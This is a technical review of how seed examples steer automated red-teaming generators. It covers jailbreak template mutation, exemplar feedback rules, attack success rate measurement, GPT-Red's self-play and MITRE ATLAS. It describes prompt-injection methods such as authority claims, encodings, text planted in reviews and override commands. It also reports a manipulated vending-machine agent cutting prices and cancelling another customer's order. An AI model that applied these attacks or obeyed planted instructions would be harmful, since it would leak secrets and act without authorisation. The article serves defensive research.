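# Seed examples for automated red-teaming: hand-curated attack categories and automated ingestion from MITRE ATLAS, research papers and laboratory reports

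## What seeds are and where they enter an automated red-teaming system

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find inputs that make it misbehave. The model can produce an insult, leak a password, write malware or, if it operates software for someone, take an action nobody authorised. Human testers type prompts and read the answers. In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes the prompts. A seed is the material that second model starts from, which can be an example attack, a description of an attack method, or a statement of what the attacker wants.

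The usual reason for automating is cost. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) objected that paying people to write test cases limits their number and variety. They had a language model write half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, or more than 18,000 replies. The chatbot is long out of date, but the argument about cost has lasted. Perez and colleagues saw automated testing as a complement to human testing. In a comparison set written by paid people, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, against at most 19% in the machine-written sets, and they took the gap as a sign that the two methods find different failures. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, also treat the two methods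 as complements. They add that an automated attacker can adapt to the model under test, while developers can over-optimise for a fixed list of test prompts.

### One round of the loop

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant on a language model. The shop's developer has written a system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before every conversation. The prompt contains a discount code and an order never to reveal the code. A tester wants to know whether a customer could get the assistant to reveal it.

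The tester gives a seed and the goal (obtain the code) to the generator, the language model that writes the attacks. The generator writes a message like one a customer might send. The target, here the assistant with its system prompt, replies. A judge then reads the reply and decides whether the attack achieved its goal. Perez and colleagues describe the same round using a generator that draws a test case *x*, a target that produces an output *y*, and a function *r*(*x*, *y*) that predicts whether the output is harmful.

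The judge can be very simple. Perez and colleagues give an example in which a few lines of code look for a social security number in the output, and for the shop a program could search each reply for the discount code. Such a judge would raise few false alarms, but it would miss an assistant that spelled the code backwards or gave away half of it. Vaguer goals need a language model as judge, and someone has to check that judge. For *Bloom*, an Anthropic tool for measuring model behaviour, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores of eleven candidate judges with their own. The best judge reached a rank correlation of 0.86 and the next best 0.75. In *AdversaBench* (2026), three judges vote and a fourth model settles disagreements.

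Designs differ most in how they use the score. The simplest keeps the successful attacks and discards the rest. In *SecPO* (2026), a training method against prompt injection, the generator receives its earlier attempts, the target's responses and a score from 1 to 10 for each, then produces a short analysis and a revised attack. *AdversaBench* allows up to five such iterations. Padmakumar and colleagues use the score to train the generator itself by reinforcement learning: output from which no attack can be extracted gets a low reward, a well-formed attack that fails gets a slightly higher one, and a successful attack gets a high one. In designs that feed the score back to the generator, the seed alone guides the first round, while later rounds also draw on whatever has worked so far.

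### Three things that papers call a seed

The word "seed" is a nuisance in this literature, because authors apply it to objects that do quite different work.

An exemplar is a complete example attack. It usually enters through few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a handful of examples in its prompt and continues the pattern without any training. Perez and colleagues first gave their generator only the opening of a numbered list of questions. In the few-shot version, they filled the first five places with questions from the earlier run, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, and the model continued the list. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) started with small sets of human-written prompts and replaced them as it found better ones. A generator can also modify the text of an exemplar directly.

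A technique description has a name and a definition but no finished attack. An attack goal specifies only what the target should end up doing. For the discount code the three would look like this:

| Kind of seed | For the shop's assistant | What the generator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | The full text of a message that once drew a confidential detail out of another shop's assistant, its writer posing as a technician | A version that fits this shop, or a variation |
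| Technique description | The name "authority claim" and one sentence of definition: the writer claims a position that would entitle them to the information | The whole message, including which position to claim |
| Attack goal | A statement that the assistant's reply should contain the discount code | The entire approach |

An exemplar contains a goal and a method of attack as well as its wording, even if nobody has stated them. Mehrabi and colleagues encountered this when they let new prompts replace the hand-written ones, oldest first. Once the originals were gone, the generator could drift from the initial intent. Unlike the other two, an attack goal is also needed by the judge. Microsoft builds that difference into PyRIT, its framework for testing AI systems. A "SeedObjective" records what the attacker is trying to achieve, and the scoring components read it. A "SeedPrompt" holds content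 that PyRIT sends to the target or uses as a template or example. If the tester supplies no SeedPrompt, most PyRIT attacks send the objective itself, so the same sentence serves as both goal and attack. This practice is common and probably explains some of the confusion.

Other authors define seeds differently, so a finding about "seed prompts" in one system may not apply to another. Padmakumar and colleagues start from a goal in plain language and have a large model produce two kinds of "seeds" from it. Some narrow the goal, for example from malware in general to a script that deletes a user's files. The others are technique descriptions, which give methods for disguising a request. They took their goals from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, but deliberately left out its ready-made adversarial prompts, so their generator works without exemplars. In *AdversaBench*, a seed is an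 ordinary test task, such as a request for text of an exact length, together with a reference answer and a description of correct behaviour. The generator alters the task until the target fails. For Gupta and colleagues, the "seed" is a whole configuration file containing a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts and the choice of models, and they ask users to cite it alongside every result. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditing tool with more than 170 built-in seeds, the seeds are instructions from which the generator builds a scenario.

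### Goal, delivery and construction

Attacks can differ in more than their goals. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of how attackers build malicious instructions for language models, separates the goal from the delivery (how the text reaches the model) and the construction (how the text is built, apart from its request). An attacker who wants the discount code can type into the shop's chat window or plant text in a product review that the assistant will read when a shopper asks about the product. Either text could claim authority, set the request inside a fictional story or hide it in an encoding. A tester who collects exemplars on a hundred topics may therefore find that they all use the same construction.

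The two forms of prompt injection also differ in delivery. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user, as in the chat window, and indirect if a third party places the text in material that the model reads, as in the product review. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training that tries to obtain content the model has learned to refuse. The categories overlap, but the attack on the shop's assistant is only an injection, because the shop's instructions forbid reading out the discount code and safety training normally does not.

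NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups the terms somewhat differently and places jailbreaks among "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's main user. It uses a separate term, prompt extraction, for stealing system instructions. A customer who types an attack on the discount code is carrying out a direct prompt injection by either account. OWASP, a software-security organisation that ranks the risks of language-model applications, has a category for the resulting leak. Its 2026 list renamed that category "hidden context exposure", according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

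The boundary matters when choosing seeds because many jailbreak collections consist of requests for harmful content, with no application rules for the attacker to override. The shop's tester can reuse the way these prompts are constructed, but not their goals.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure of all this is the attack success rate, or ASR. Suppose a tester has *n* attack goals and allows *K* attempts at each. Let *J* be 1 if the judge counts attempt *k* at goal *i* as a success, and 0 otherwise. Then

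$$\text{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1\le k\le K} J_{i,k}$$

A goal counts as achieved if any one of the attempts succeeds. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the name is therefore misleading: the rate is a share of goals and not of attacks. It also depends heavily on *K*. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

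$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An assistant that leaks its code once in a hundred tries has an expected attack success rate (ASR) of 1% with one attempt, 63% with a hundred and 98% with 392.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison of two attack methods on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a 2023 model. One method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31, but the first had 392 responses per goal to choose from and the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 unmodified requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to the 7-billion-parameter version, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88%, with a different judge. Much of the success credited to clever jailbreaks may have come from repeated sampling.

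An average ASR measured with one attempt per goal can't be converted into a many-attempt ASR without knowing how the successes are distributed across goals. For example, suppose two assistants are each tested on ten goals. Attacks on the first succeed 20% of the time for every goal, while attacks on the second always succeed for two goals and never for the other eight. Both assistants have an expected ASR of 20% with one attempt per goal, but with fifty attempts the first assistant's ASR rises to almost 100% and the second's stays at 20%.

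The judge's mistakes enter as well. If the true success rate for single attempts is α, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two, one comes out at 46% and the other at 60%. And even a perfect judge would leave open how many kinds of attack had worked. For that, testers use coverage, the share of categories with at least one success in a taxonomy (a structured list of attack types, such as the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS).

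### Evaluation and training data

A developer can use the attacks the loop produces to evaluate a model or to train the target to withstand them. For evaluation, Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. For training, *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the generator, target and judge together and rewards the target according to the judge's scores of its replies. *SecPO* also uses its loop for adversarial training.

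Variety matters to both uses, but more to training. One message that reliably extracts the discount code is enough to show the shop that it has a problem, but training on a thousand rewordings of that message would mostly teach the assistant to resist that message. In 2022 Perez and colleagues trained a generator by reinforcement learning until it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and found that 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The generator had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Damianakis and Psounis see a related gap in current defences because adversarial training includes few encoded or reworded attacks, even though models can still read such text. Lack of variety also limits testing, because a clean result is evidence only about the kinds of attack that the generator tried.

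More computing power alone will not supply the variety. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are around 10 to the power of 250 possible texts of 50 tokens (the word fragments that models read), far too many to search blindly. A search that makes small changes to known attacks stays close to them. Damianakis and Psounis expect that paraphrasing can turn one attack into another with the same construction, but that such a search rarely gets from one construction to another. This is still partly conjecture, but if it is right, a generator will seldom find a construction that is far from everything in its seeds.

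In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) blame reliance on seed instructions for the narrow range of meaning in generated attacks, and their system guides the generator with personas instead. But a persona is also a starting point for the generator, so they have arguably changed the kind of seed rather than removed it.

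## How example attacks steer what the generator writes

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it assigns a probability to every possible token, given all the text so far, and the next token is a random draw from those probabilities. Exemplars in the prompt belong to the text so far, so they change the odds of every token in the attack that follows. With an instruction *I*, an attack goal *g* and exemplars *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, the probability of a new attack *x* with *L* tokens is

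$$p(x\mid I,g,e_1,\dots,e_k)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},I,g,e_1,\dots,e_k)$$

Swapping one example attack for another changes the distribution of attacks the generator writes, even though its weights stay the same. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024) applies this to attacks on image generators, using the results of earlier attempts as examples and without training the attack generator.

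The instruction also steers what the generator writes. Perez and colleagues tested whether their chatbot would give out contact details. When they changed a few words in the heading of the generator's numbered list, the questions moved from phone numbers to home addresses, email addresses or social security numbers. The 100,000 questions about phone numbers drew 3,206 replies that contained one. An instruction like this sets the topic but not the approach, whereas examples also convey length, tone and approach, including features that nobody meant to pass on. In another test, Perez and colleagues listed 31 protected groups, showed the generator five at a time under a heading about equal respect, and collected 10,000 further names. The generator copied the form of the entries better than the idea behind them, and its additions included "people who like brunch" and "Gnomes".

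### Number, order, similarity and quality

Systems from 2022 and 2023 typically showed the generator three to five exemplars at a time. The number of exemplars that work matters, but less so if the system can replace the ones that fail. FLIRT, by Mehrabi and colleagues, attacked image generators and varied how many of the four starting exemplars produced an unsafe picture. Under its most effective updating rule, over 90% of the prompts it wrote succeeded when two of the starting exemplars worked, and over 40% succeeded when none did.

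The order of the exemplars matters because rearranging them changes the generator's input. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore treat the exemplars as an ordered list, and their scoring method puts a new prompt in the same position as the one it replaces. Perez and colleagues drew new exemplars for every attack, which at least keeps one unlucky order from affecting a whole run.

Exemplars that resemble one another give the generator a tighter pattern to continue. One version of Mehrabi and colleagues' system rewards dissimilar exemplars. As they increased the weight of this reward, the generator repeated itself less, but its prompts succeeded less often.

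Quality depends partly on detail. With a detailed instruction and detailed exemplars, 93.2% of FLIRT's prompts succeeded against the standard version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Making only the exemplars less descriptive lowered the rate to 79.3%, and making the instruction vaguer too lowered it to 69.5%. These figures come from one generator and one target, both long out of date, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

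### Anchoring

A generator that continues a pattern will copy whatever its examples have in common. If the shop's tester supplies three messages from people posing as a technician, a manager and an auditor, the generator will very probably write a fourth from another impostor, and is unlikely to hide the request in an encoding. The wording will differ each time, because sampling is random and the prompt usually includes an instruction to write something new. This tendency to vary wording more readily than method is called anchoring.

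Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe a system in *GPTFUZZER* that rewrites human-written jailbreaks. They acknowledge that the results often share expressions or structures with the originals, and that new attack patterns are hard to find this way. Diao and colleagues plotted attacks by similarity of meaning and found that those from several seed-based methods largely overlapped with the seeds.

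Mehrabi and colleagues found that many of FLIRT's prompts had little overlap with any seed. They compared each generated prompt with the most similar seed, using a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. When they instead made 1,000 prompts by swapping words, deleting sentences and adding detail, the results stayed close to the originals. So a language model varies its wording much more than simple editing does. But the score doesn't show whether the method has changed, because two authority claims with no phrase in common would count as quite different. A proper test of anchoring would label the construction technique of each seed and each output and count how often they differ.

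### Perez and colleagues: exemplars drawn by score

Perez and colleagues produced their half-million questions by zero-shot generation, in which the generator sees an instruction and no exemplars. For each new question in the few-shot version, they drew five of these as exemplars, with the chance of choosing question *i* proportional to

$$e^{r_i/T}$$

where *rᵢ* is the classifier's probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive and *T* is a temperature. They called the method stochastic few-shot generation. At a temperature of 1, a question that scored 0.9 is only about twice as likely to enter the prompt as one that scored 0.1. At 0.1, the value in their main experiment, it is about 3,000 times as likely. Offensive replies rose from 3.7% to 7.7%, with little loss of variety.

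A second experiment used a much smaller generator, with 7 billion parameters, and tried several temperatures. Without exemplars, 4.3% of the replies and 4.8% of the questions were offensive. With exemplars, at the lowest temperature (0.001), the figures were 13.4% and 36.1%. Self-BLEU, which measures how much a question's short word sequences overlap with those of others in the set, barely changed, from 32.5 to 33.7 (a lower score means more variety). The questions were about as varied in wording as before, but far more of them used the same approach of being offensive first, a change that Self-BLEU alone would not have revealed.

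### GPTFuzzer: mutation of human-written templates

Yu and colleagues based their design on fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. Their seeds were 77 jailbreak templates from the internet, reusable texts with a gap for the harmful request. Each template therefore contains a method of attack but not its goal. In each round, the system selects a template, has ChatGPT rewrite it, inserts a request and sends the result to the target. Yu and colleagues trained a judge on hand-labelled replies to assess the target's responses, and any template that succeeds joins the pool.

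ChatGPT can rewrite templates in five ways: writing a new one in the same style, merging two, adding text at the start, shortening, and rephrasing. Merging worked best on its own. Against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the best template from a merging-only run succeeded on 47 of 100 test questions, compared with 32 for rephrasing only and 60 for all five together. That fits with anchoring, since merging two templates at least combines two methods.

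The choice of which template to rewrite next is a trade-off between what has worked and what nobody has tried. One standard rule, called UCB, gives each template the score

$$\bar r+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

and picks the highest. Here *r̄* is the template's average reward so far, *n* the number of times the system has selected it, *N* the number of rounds and *c* a constant. The first term favours templates with a good record. The second is large for templates that have had few chances, and it shrinks with each selection.

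Yu and colleagues found that UCB could still keep selecting an early success and its descendants. Their own rule, MCTS-Explore, arranges the templates in a family tree and works down from the root, choosing the highest-scoring child at each level. Unlike ordinary tree search, it has a fixed probability of stopping early, so that older templates can be selected again, and it gives a smaller reward for a success the longer the template's line of descent. With MCTS-Explore, the best template succeeded on 60% of the questions and the best five together succeeded on 87%. The corresponding figures were 55% and 81% for UCB, and 37% and 55% for random selection.

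The GPTFuzzer paper also tests how much seed quality matters, again on Llama 2. The human-written templates had failed on 46 of the 100 questions. GPTFuzzer attacked each of those 46 separately, with at most 500 queries per question. In a second test, it searched for templates that work across all 100 questions, with 50,000 queries in total.

| Starting templates | Hard questions broken (of 46) | Average queries | ASR, best template | ASR, best five templates |
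|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| Those that had broken at least one question | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five most successful | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| Those that had broken none | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

Good seeds made an enormous difference with a small budget but almost none with a large one. With the large budget, the failed templates did slightly better than the ones that had worked, though this is probably noise. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failed templates still contained sound methods in a form too weak for this target. If so, whether a seed's exact text succeeds is a poor guide to how useful its method is.

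The number of different seeds may matter more. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with failed templates on Vicuna-7B, the weakest of their three targets. Only one of the 77 templates had failed on that model, so the search had a single starting point, and its best template succeeded on only around 40% of the questions. The search on ChatGPT started from three failed templates and found one that succeeded on all of the questions.

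Rewriting a template without feedback achieved little. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template five times without telling it what had worked. Together, the five rewrites got Llama 2 models to answer fewer than 20% of the questions, while GPTFuzzer's five best templates got answers to around 80% even from the largest model in that family.

### Deng and colleagues: imitation with explanations

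GPTFuzzer alters one or two texts at a time. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models*, showed GPT-3.5 three human-written attacks, drawn at random from a pool, and asked for a new one in the same manner. Each example came with a short explanation of why it worked. The researchers wrote the explanations for the first attacks, and GPT-3.5 wrote one for each attack it generated. A judge then scored the harm in the target's reply from 0 to 10. Attacks whose replies scored above 5 were added to the pool with their explanations.

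The explanations put a method into words, so an exemplar with an explanation is close to an exemplar combined with a technique description.

Across eight sensitive topics, GPT-3.5's replies to the generated attacks had an average harm score of 8.70, compared with 5.41 for its replies to 51 hand-written attacks from earlier research. On the other three targets, the gap was about 0.8 to 2.4 points. The comparison favors the generated attacks because the pipeline kept only those that scored well, while the hand-written ones weren't filtered this way, and because the same version of GPT-3.5 served as generator, judge and one of the targets.

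Deng and colleagues also used exemplars to direct training. After each round of training the target to refuse, they retested the original attacks and used those that still succeeded as exemplars for the next batch. The new training data therefore clustered around the target's remaining weaknesses. Anchoring helps here because the developer wants many variations on a known weakness.

### FLIRT's feedback loop

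FLIRT uses feedback to update the exemplars. The generator starts with an instruction and four human-written prompts and writes a fifth. If the new prompt fails, the generator tries again with the same exemplars. If it succeeds, it may replace one of them, and the generator continues from the updated list. Mehrabi and colleagues ran 1,000 such rounds at a time and compared several replacement rules.

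Under first-in-first-out, a successful new prompt goes to the end of the list and the oldest example drops out, so four successes remove every human-written seed. Under last-in-first-out, the first success replaces the last seed and each later success replaces the one before it, so three of the four seeds remain for the whole run.

The scoring rule compares whole lists. It tries the new prompt in each position and keeps whichever list, including the unchanged one, has the highest value of

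$$\text{Score}(X)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,O_i(X)$$

where each *Oᵢ* is an objective and λᵢ its weight. If effectiveness is the only objective, this simply means that the new prompt replaces the weakest exemplar, provided it scores higher. A second objective can reward dissimilar exemplars, by adding up how much each pair differs in meaning. A fourth rule, Scoring-LIFO, replaces only the most recent success and normally only with something better. If several rounds pass without a change, it forces one.

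The results below are for Stable Diffusion, averaged over three sets of seeds, and for GPT-Neo, a small language model that Mehrabi and colleagues tried to provoke into toxic replies. The scoring rule optimised only for effectiveness. "Distinct" is the share of generated prompts that did not repeat an earlier one.

| Rule | Stable Diffusion: success | Distinct | GPT-Neo: success | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
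| First-in-first-out | 54.2% | 40.3% | 38.8% | 93.8% |
| Last-in-first-out | 63.1% | 94.2% | 46.2% | 94.4% |
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% | 50.9% | 84.8% |
| Scoring-LIFO | 69.7% | 97.3% | 52.4% | 95.3% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 33.6% | 97.8% | 9.9% | 100.0% |

The last row shows the method of Perez and colleagues, which was at a disadvantage in this comparison. It depends on a large pool of earlier questions, and Mehrabi and colleagues gave it 1,000 prompts instead of the original half a million.

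The choice of seeds made a large difference even with feedback. Under last-in-first-out, the success rate on Stable Diffusion had a standard deviation of 26.7 percentage points across the three seed sets, compared with 13.5 under scoring. Last-in-first-out is likely to be sensitive to the seeds because it never replaces most of them. First-in-first-out varied less on this target but even more on one of the versions with safety features, so with only three seed sets the pattern is tentative.

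### Two rounds in the shop

Suppose the shop's tester starts with four exemplars, and the judge gives partial credit for fragments of the discount code. A is an authority claim (scored 0.6), B sets the request in a story (0.3), C uses an encoding (0.2) and D asks for a summary of the assistant's instructions (0.4). The generator then writes two more authority claims, N1 in the first round, which scores 0.8, and N2 in the second, which scores 0.9. In practice different lists of exemplars would lead to different attacks, but holding the attacks fixed shows what each rule does.

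| Rule | List after round one | List after round two | Authority claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out | B, C, D, N1 | C, D, N1, N2 | 2 of 4 |
| Last-in-first-out | A, B, C, N1 | A, B, C, N2 | 2 of 4 |
| Scoring, effectiveness only | A, B, N1, D | A, N2, N1, D | 3 of 4 |
| Scoring, with dissimilarity | N1, B, C, D | N2, B, C, D | 1 of 4 |

The third row shows how feedback narrows the pool. The encoding and the story were removed first because they had the lowest scores. Three of the four exemplars are now authority claims, which makes a fourth more likely. If it scores higher than the other exemplar's 0.4, it will replace that exemplar and all four will be authority claims. First-in-first-out would reach the same state after two more successful authority claims. Last-in-first-out can't, because A, B and C never leave the list.

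The fourth row weights effectiveness and dissimilarity equally, with an assumed dissimilarity of 0.1 for two exemplars that use the same construction and 0.9 for any other pair. In round two, replacing the encoding with N2 would add 0.7 to total effectiveness but reduce total dissimilarity by 0.8. Replacing N1, the other authority claim, adds only 0.1 to effectiveness but leaves dissimilarity unchanged, so N2 takes its place. Real similarity scores are less clear-cut. FLIRT's measure compares the meaning of sentences, and it might well rate a technician and a store manager as different enough to keep both.

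### Mode collapse

Anchoring affects the first attack, before any score exists. Mode collapse comes from the feedback, when the generator finds something that works and repeats it. Mehrabi and colleagues saw an extreme case when they replaced their generator with BLOOM, another small language model. Against one version of Stable Diffusion with mild safety features, 86.6% of the prompts under the scoring rule succeeded, but only 3.9% were distinct, or about 39 in 1,000 rounds.

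Training the generator makes collapse even more likely, because the change is in the weights and a fresh set of exemplars will not undo it. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies collapse as a weakness of generators trained by reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues had anticipated the problem and penalized the generator for drifting from the model they started with. With a strong penalty, 13.9% of the replies were offensive and 60.5% of the three-word sequences in the questions were unique. With the weakest penalty they tried, 42.3% of the replies were offensive and 23.3% of the sequences were unique. The generator with the weakest penalty was the one that had settled on questions about being invisible.

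### GPT-Red

All of these generators are small or old by now. A frontier model has been trained on a great deal of text about attacks, so it may need fewer examples. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. The paper calls this the largest documented safety training run.

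GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which the generator and its targets train against each other. Each round starts with an ordinary task for an AI agent, such as a web search or a coding task. The system picks one place where an outsider could plant text and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent send a secret key to an outside address. In the shop example, the place could be a product review and the goal could be to get the discount code. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target and revises it based on the target's response. It submits a final version when it judges the attack ready or runs out of time. Automatic checks give no reward for an attack that a real outsider could not have carried out. Otherwise, GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack achieves the goal, and the target gets one if it resists and finishes the user's task. Both then receive a training update.

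In early runs with a single target, GPT-Red's predecessors often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training the generator against a target that did not learn also made collapse more likely, and it produced attacks that worked mainly on that target. OpenAI addressed this by training against many targets, especially ones with different strengths. Any single trick fails against some of these targets, so the generator has to learn each one's weaknesses. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed targets and replayed the successful attacks on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the generator had adapted to each target, though the test does not show how many construction techniques it used.

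Early in training, GPT-Red wrote plain commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it wrote text that imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. Wallace and colleagues believe this method was new when GPT-Red found it, although other researchers found it at about the same time. This is the best evidence so far that a generator can go beyond familiar methods, and doing so required reinforcement learning on a very large scale rather than a better prompt.

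OpenAI compared models with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which the humans had planted instructions for AI agents. The researchers removed the human attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red, also with access to the target, had the highest average success rate by a wide margin. According to a footnote in the paper, this does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, since humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not consider. The competition had already fixed the scenarios and goals, so the comparison did not test the ability to come up with them, where people may still be ahead.

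GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 for sale at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Despite all of GPT-Red's training, its method was an authority claim, with fabricated data that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

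Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's behaviour is "highly controllable" with few-shot examples or general guidance on strategy, and that it shows strong diversity across attempts at the same task. They base both claims on "qualitative inspection", meaning that they read the outputs and formed a view, and they report no measurement. The claim about control is plausible, since GPT-Red started as a model that follows instructions well and its training included ordinary tasks to preserve that skill. But nobody has reported how often GPT-Red keeps to an example's method, or whether examples help it find attacks that it would otherwise miss, which matters to anyone building a seed set.

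OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the competition scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. This result shows resistance to GPT-Red, but the training and test attacks came from the same generator, so any kind of attack that GPT-Red doesn't generate is missing from both. The human attacks from the competition are a partial check. After a person corrected one grading error, none of them counted as successful against GPT-5.6, but people had written them against older models.

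### Generators without handwritten exemplars

Another response to anchoring is to leave out the example attacks. AutoRed, Diao and colleagues' system, starts from personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that a language model derived from web text. The generator writes a harmful request from one persona's point of view. In the first stage, Diao and colleagues tried a small batch of these requests on six small target models and counted how many models each request broke. They then trained a verifier model to predict this count from the request's text alone. In the second stage, the generator wrote requests in bulk, and those the verifier scored as weak went back for revision. The requests with the top predicted score of 6 became a test set of 820 prompts, and those with a score of 5 became a set of 6,342.

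AutoRed's harder set had an ASR of 81.8% on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, compared with 5.5% for GPTFuzzer and 74.9% for ReNeLLM, another system that rewrites seeds. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 43.5%, 0.6% and 9.7%, in the same order. On DeepSeek's chat model, however, a method that disguises requests as code scored 87.0%, higher than AutoRed's 83.8%.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from dropping the seeds. The verifier had selected prompts likely to break all six small targets, and this selection clearly helped, because the set with the lower predicted score reached only 29.2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Separating the effects would require putting seed-based attacks through the same verifier and revisions. The claim of greater variety also needs qualification. AutoRed's prompts lie well apart from those of the seed-based methods when mapped by meaning, but each one opens with a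 persona description, so prompts on many different topics may still share one construction.

Diao and colleagues also chose the persona collection, wrote the template that turns a persona into a request, and picked a generator that follows instructions well and has weak safety training, so that it would seldom refuse. Their choice of six targets determined what the verifier learned to count as a strong attack.

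Padmakumar and colleagues also use no examples and have a large model write technique descriptions instead. This avoids anchoring the generator to any particular example, but the large model can only describe methods that are in its training data or that it can work out. If a technique appeared after the model's training cutoff, someone has to add a description, or the generator has to rediscover the technique by trial and error, as GPT-Red did with imitation reasoning.

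## How MITRE ATLAS and other taxonomies organise attacks

Published catalogues are the obvious source of technique descriptions, and the best known for AI systems is ATLAS. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains it as a companion to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave inside computer networks. Both catalogues help defenders recognise and describe attacks. Whether such a catalogue also helps a generator write attacks depends on which differences between attacks its categories capture.

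### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

In ATT&CK, a tactic is the "why" of an intruder's action and a technique is the "how", according to dogesec, a threat-intelligence software company. For example, Credential Access, the theft of account names and passwords, is a tactic, and logging a victim's keystrokes is one way to achieve it. Many techniques are divided into more specific sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone in the October 2026 release of ATT&CK.

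ATLAS has the same structure. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, contains 16 tactics, 14 of which link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, from Reconnaissance to Impact. The two that exist only in ATLAS are AI Model Access, which covers ways of getting to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

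ATLAS has grown quickly. When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website, it contained 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques. By version 5.0.0 in September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations (defensive measures) and 33 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for version 5.1.0 in November 2025, and LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same totals for version 5.4.0. An unofficial automatic index of MITRE's May 2026 data file (MITRE, 2026) lists 101 techniques. ATLAS now has a new release every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), so totals are hard to compare without release numbers.

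Every ATLAS entry has a permanent identifier. AML.TA0002 is the tactic Reconnaissance, AML.T0051 is the technique LLM Prompt Injection, and AML.T0051.001 is its sub-technique Indirect. AML.CS0035 is a case study about data leaking from Slack's AI assistant. The attacker in that case was a security firm, so case studies don't always describe crimes. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* repository puts everything in a single YAML file, a plain-text format that programs can read. dogesec works with the same content in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. Each technique's entry includes its name, description, dates, references, maturity level and the kinds of system it applies to.

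The maturity level grades the evidence for a technique. MITRE introduced it in version 5.0.0 with three values:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident involving an AI-enabled system.

These grades can help a tester decide what to try first, but they make a poor filter. Extract LLM System Prompt, the entry closest to the shop's problem, is graded Feasible in the July 2026 file, so a tester who kept only the Realized techniques would drop the test the shop most needs. Some grades also look doubtful. MITRE added Deepfake-Assisted Phishing in April 2026 and rated it Feasible, although the entry's references include a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE may intend the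 higher grades for attacks on AI systems, and these deepfakes fooled people, but the parent entry, Phishing, is graded Realized.

### What one entry gives a generator

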